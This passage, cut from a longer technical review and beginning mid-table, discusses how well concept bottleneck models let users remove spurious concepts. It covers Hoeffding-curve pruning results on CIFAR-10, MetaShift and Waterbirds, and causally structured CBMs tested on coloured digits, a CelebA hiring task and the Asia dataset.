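| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 0.4% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| CUB | 72% | 24% | 44.1% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet | 72% | 3.8% | 41.2% | 60.5% |

Curves alone don't explain the result. Another method that fits a curve for each concept chose 40% copies on Waterbirds.

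The test doesn't fully solve the problem for a user who wants to delete "beach", because a degraded copy of a concept is redundant only while the original is on the list. Once the original is deleted, the copy may be the best remaining source of the same information, in which case a refit would tend to select it. The theorem doesn't exclude "lake" either. In the Waterbirds training set, the scenery adds information about the class beyond what imperfect bird features provide, so "lake" is relevant by the theorem's definition.

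Bénard and colleagues tested deletion without refitting. On CIFAR-10, they zeroed the concepts that were plainly irrelevant to the classes they supported, such as "ruminant" for birds. The linear model's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 85.1%, and the Hoeffding model's from 96.2% to 95.1%. Part of this difference comes from the number of concepts removed, since the linear model lost 13 and the Hoeffding model lost five.

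They also pruned the spurious concept in six MetaShift scenarios. Average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.1% in the linear model and from 84.8% to 83.1% in the Hoeffding model. The Hoeffding model lost much less accuracy, but pruning was meant to raise it. That happened in only one scenario, by 0.4 points, while accuracy fell in four.

In one scenario, most training images of beds included a cat, while the test images had dogs instead. Pruning "cat" reduced the linear model's accuracy on beds from 78% to zero. Bénard and colleagues conclude that the model had relied entirely on the cat. That seems inconsistent with its 78% accuracy on beds without cats before pruning, unless dogs also raised the "cat" score. Pruning may instead have caused the drop by removing the constant part of the "cat" score, which had added to the evidence for "bed" in every image. Bénard and colleagues don't mention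 any rescaling to compensate for this.

The Hoeffding model's curves are less prone to this problem. They start at zero, are typically flat at low scores, and rise steeply once the concept appears, so pruning a curve should change little in an image that lacks the concept. After the edit, the model still classified 82% of the beds correctly, down from 87%. Bénard and colleagues also report that it outperforms the linear model on Waterbirds after such interventions.

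### Arranging the concepts in a causal graph

The designs so far let every concept influence every class and leave it to training or the user to remove the wrong links. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to remove them beforehand. An algorithm searches the data for concepts and classes that depend on each other, and a language model with access to relevant documents judges each link whose direction the data leave open. It gives the link a direction or discards it as spurious, by majority over ten queries. Each variable is then a weighted sum of its direct causes:

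$$V_i = \sum_{j \in \text{causes of } i} \theta_{ij}(x)\, V_j .$$

Discarding a link works like pruning a concept for one class before training. De Felice and colleagues tried this on a model that had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. All odd digits were green in training, and the test images reversed the colours. The algorithm found the link between colour and parity, and the language model correctly removed it.

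The model still failed on the test images, as did all the other CBMs tested. The network that reads the digits had learned to use colour, so colour still affected the predictions through the digit scores, even without a direct link in the final layer. When the experimenters supplied the true digit for each image, accuracy on parity rose to about 90%, much higher than in the other models. The final layer had therefore learned the right rule, and the failures came from the digit scores it was given. Even a perfect deletion in the final layer can't repair concept neurons that have learned the spurious feature.

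A graph helps when a user wants to block one route between named concepts. In an invented hiring task built on CelebA, attractiveness affected the decision only through a concept called "qualified". Fixing the value of "qualified" reduced the effect of attractiveness to zero in the causal model. In an ordinary linear CBM, where every concept connects directly to the decision, the measured effect rose from 12.3% to 21.9%.

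But the weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ depend on the input, so information can bypass the concepts. De Felice and colleagues removed some concepts from Asia, a synthetic data set about lung disease, and trained the models without them. A linear CBM's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 56.0%, while the causal model's fell only from 71.4% to 70.8%, because information about the missing concepts still reached the prediction through its weights. They present this as a strength, and it is one when someone leaves a concept off the list by accident. But a user who removed the concept on purpose would have the same problem as with a residual path.
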